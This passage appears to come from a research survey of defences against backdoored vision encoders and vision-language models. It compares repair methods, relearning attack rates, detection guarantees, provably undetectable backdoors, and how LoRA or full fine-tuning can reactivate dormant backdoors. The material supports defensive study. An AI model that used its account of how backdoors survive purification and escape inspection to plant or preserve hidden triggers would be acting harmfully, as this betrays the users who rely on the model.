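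The constant $\rho$ sets the size of the shift. Because of this shift, the model has to classify triggered images correctly even when its weights move part of the way back toward their backdoored values, which pushes the solution further from those values.

After the relearning test, attack success averaged 4.6% on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 and 7.5% on Tiny-ImageNet. The repair lowered clean accuracy by about 2 points on CIFAR-10 and 5 on Tiny-ImageNet. Although PAM needs labels, a defender could apply its shift without them to SSL-Cleanse's unlabelled removal loss, which already uses a recovered trigger. Whether the removal would then last is an open question.

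*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) presents OrthoPurify, which removes the directions in the weights that the backdoor relies on. In tests on LLaVA-1.5 with 7 billion weights, 50 poisoned examples were enough to restore high attack success after pruning repairs, but attack success rose much more slowly after OrthoPurify.

Neither method comes with a guarantee. *CBD* (2023) gives conditions under which its detector is guaranteed to catch a backdoor and limits the rate of false alarms, but it doesn't remove backdoors.

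*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) proves that a defender can neutralise backdoors without finding them, but only for simple kinds of function. For example, if $f$ is linear, then $f(x) = f(x+r) - f(r)$ for any $r$, so the defender can pick $r$ at random and run the model on $x+r$ and $r$ instead of on the triggered input $x$. A deep encoder isn't linear, and no such identity is known for it.

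There are also limits to what inspection can prove. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) constructs backdoors in pretrained classifiers. No efficient test can tell these backdoors from harmless random changes to the weights, assuming that Sparse PCA, the problem of finding a hidden direction with few non-zero entries in noisy data, is hard.

### How much of the encoder to update

No single rule about how many weights to update protects against all these backdoors. Latent Backdoor relies on frozen layers, so training more layers defeats it, but full fine-tuning activates Poison-then-Hide. The retrieval backdoor survived every form of clean training that Xu and colleagues tried.

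Updating only a few weights is also risky. In one run on images of house numbers, Jin and colleagues adapted a ResNet-18 encoder with LoRA, training 2.5% of the weights. The attack succeeded 55% of the time, compared with an average of 54% after full fine-tuning. Small updates spread through the network can apparently activate a dormant backdoor as effectively as large ones. Freezing the whole encoder might keep it dormant, but would leave any active backdoor in place.

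When a defender repairs part of an encoder and tests whether the backdoor returns, the result therefore applies only to the layers and task used in the test. It no longer applies if a later user unfreezes more layers or trains the encoder for something else. This matters most for defenders who pass the encoder on, because they can't know how others will train it.
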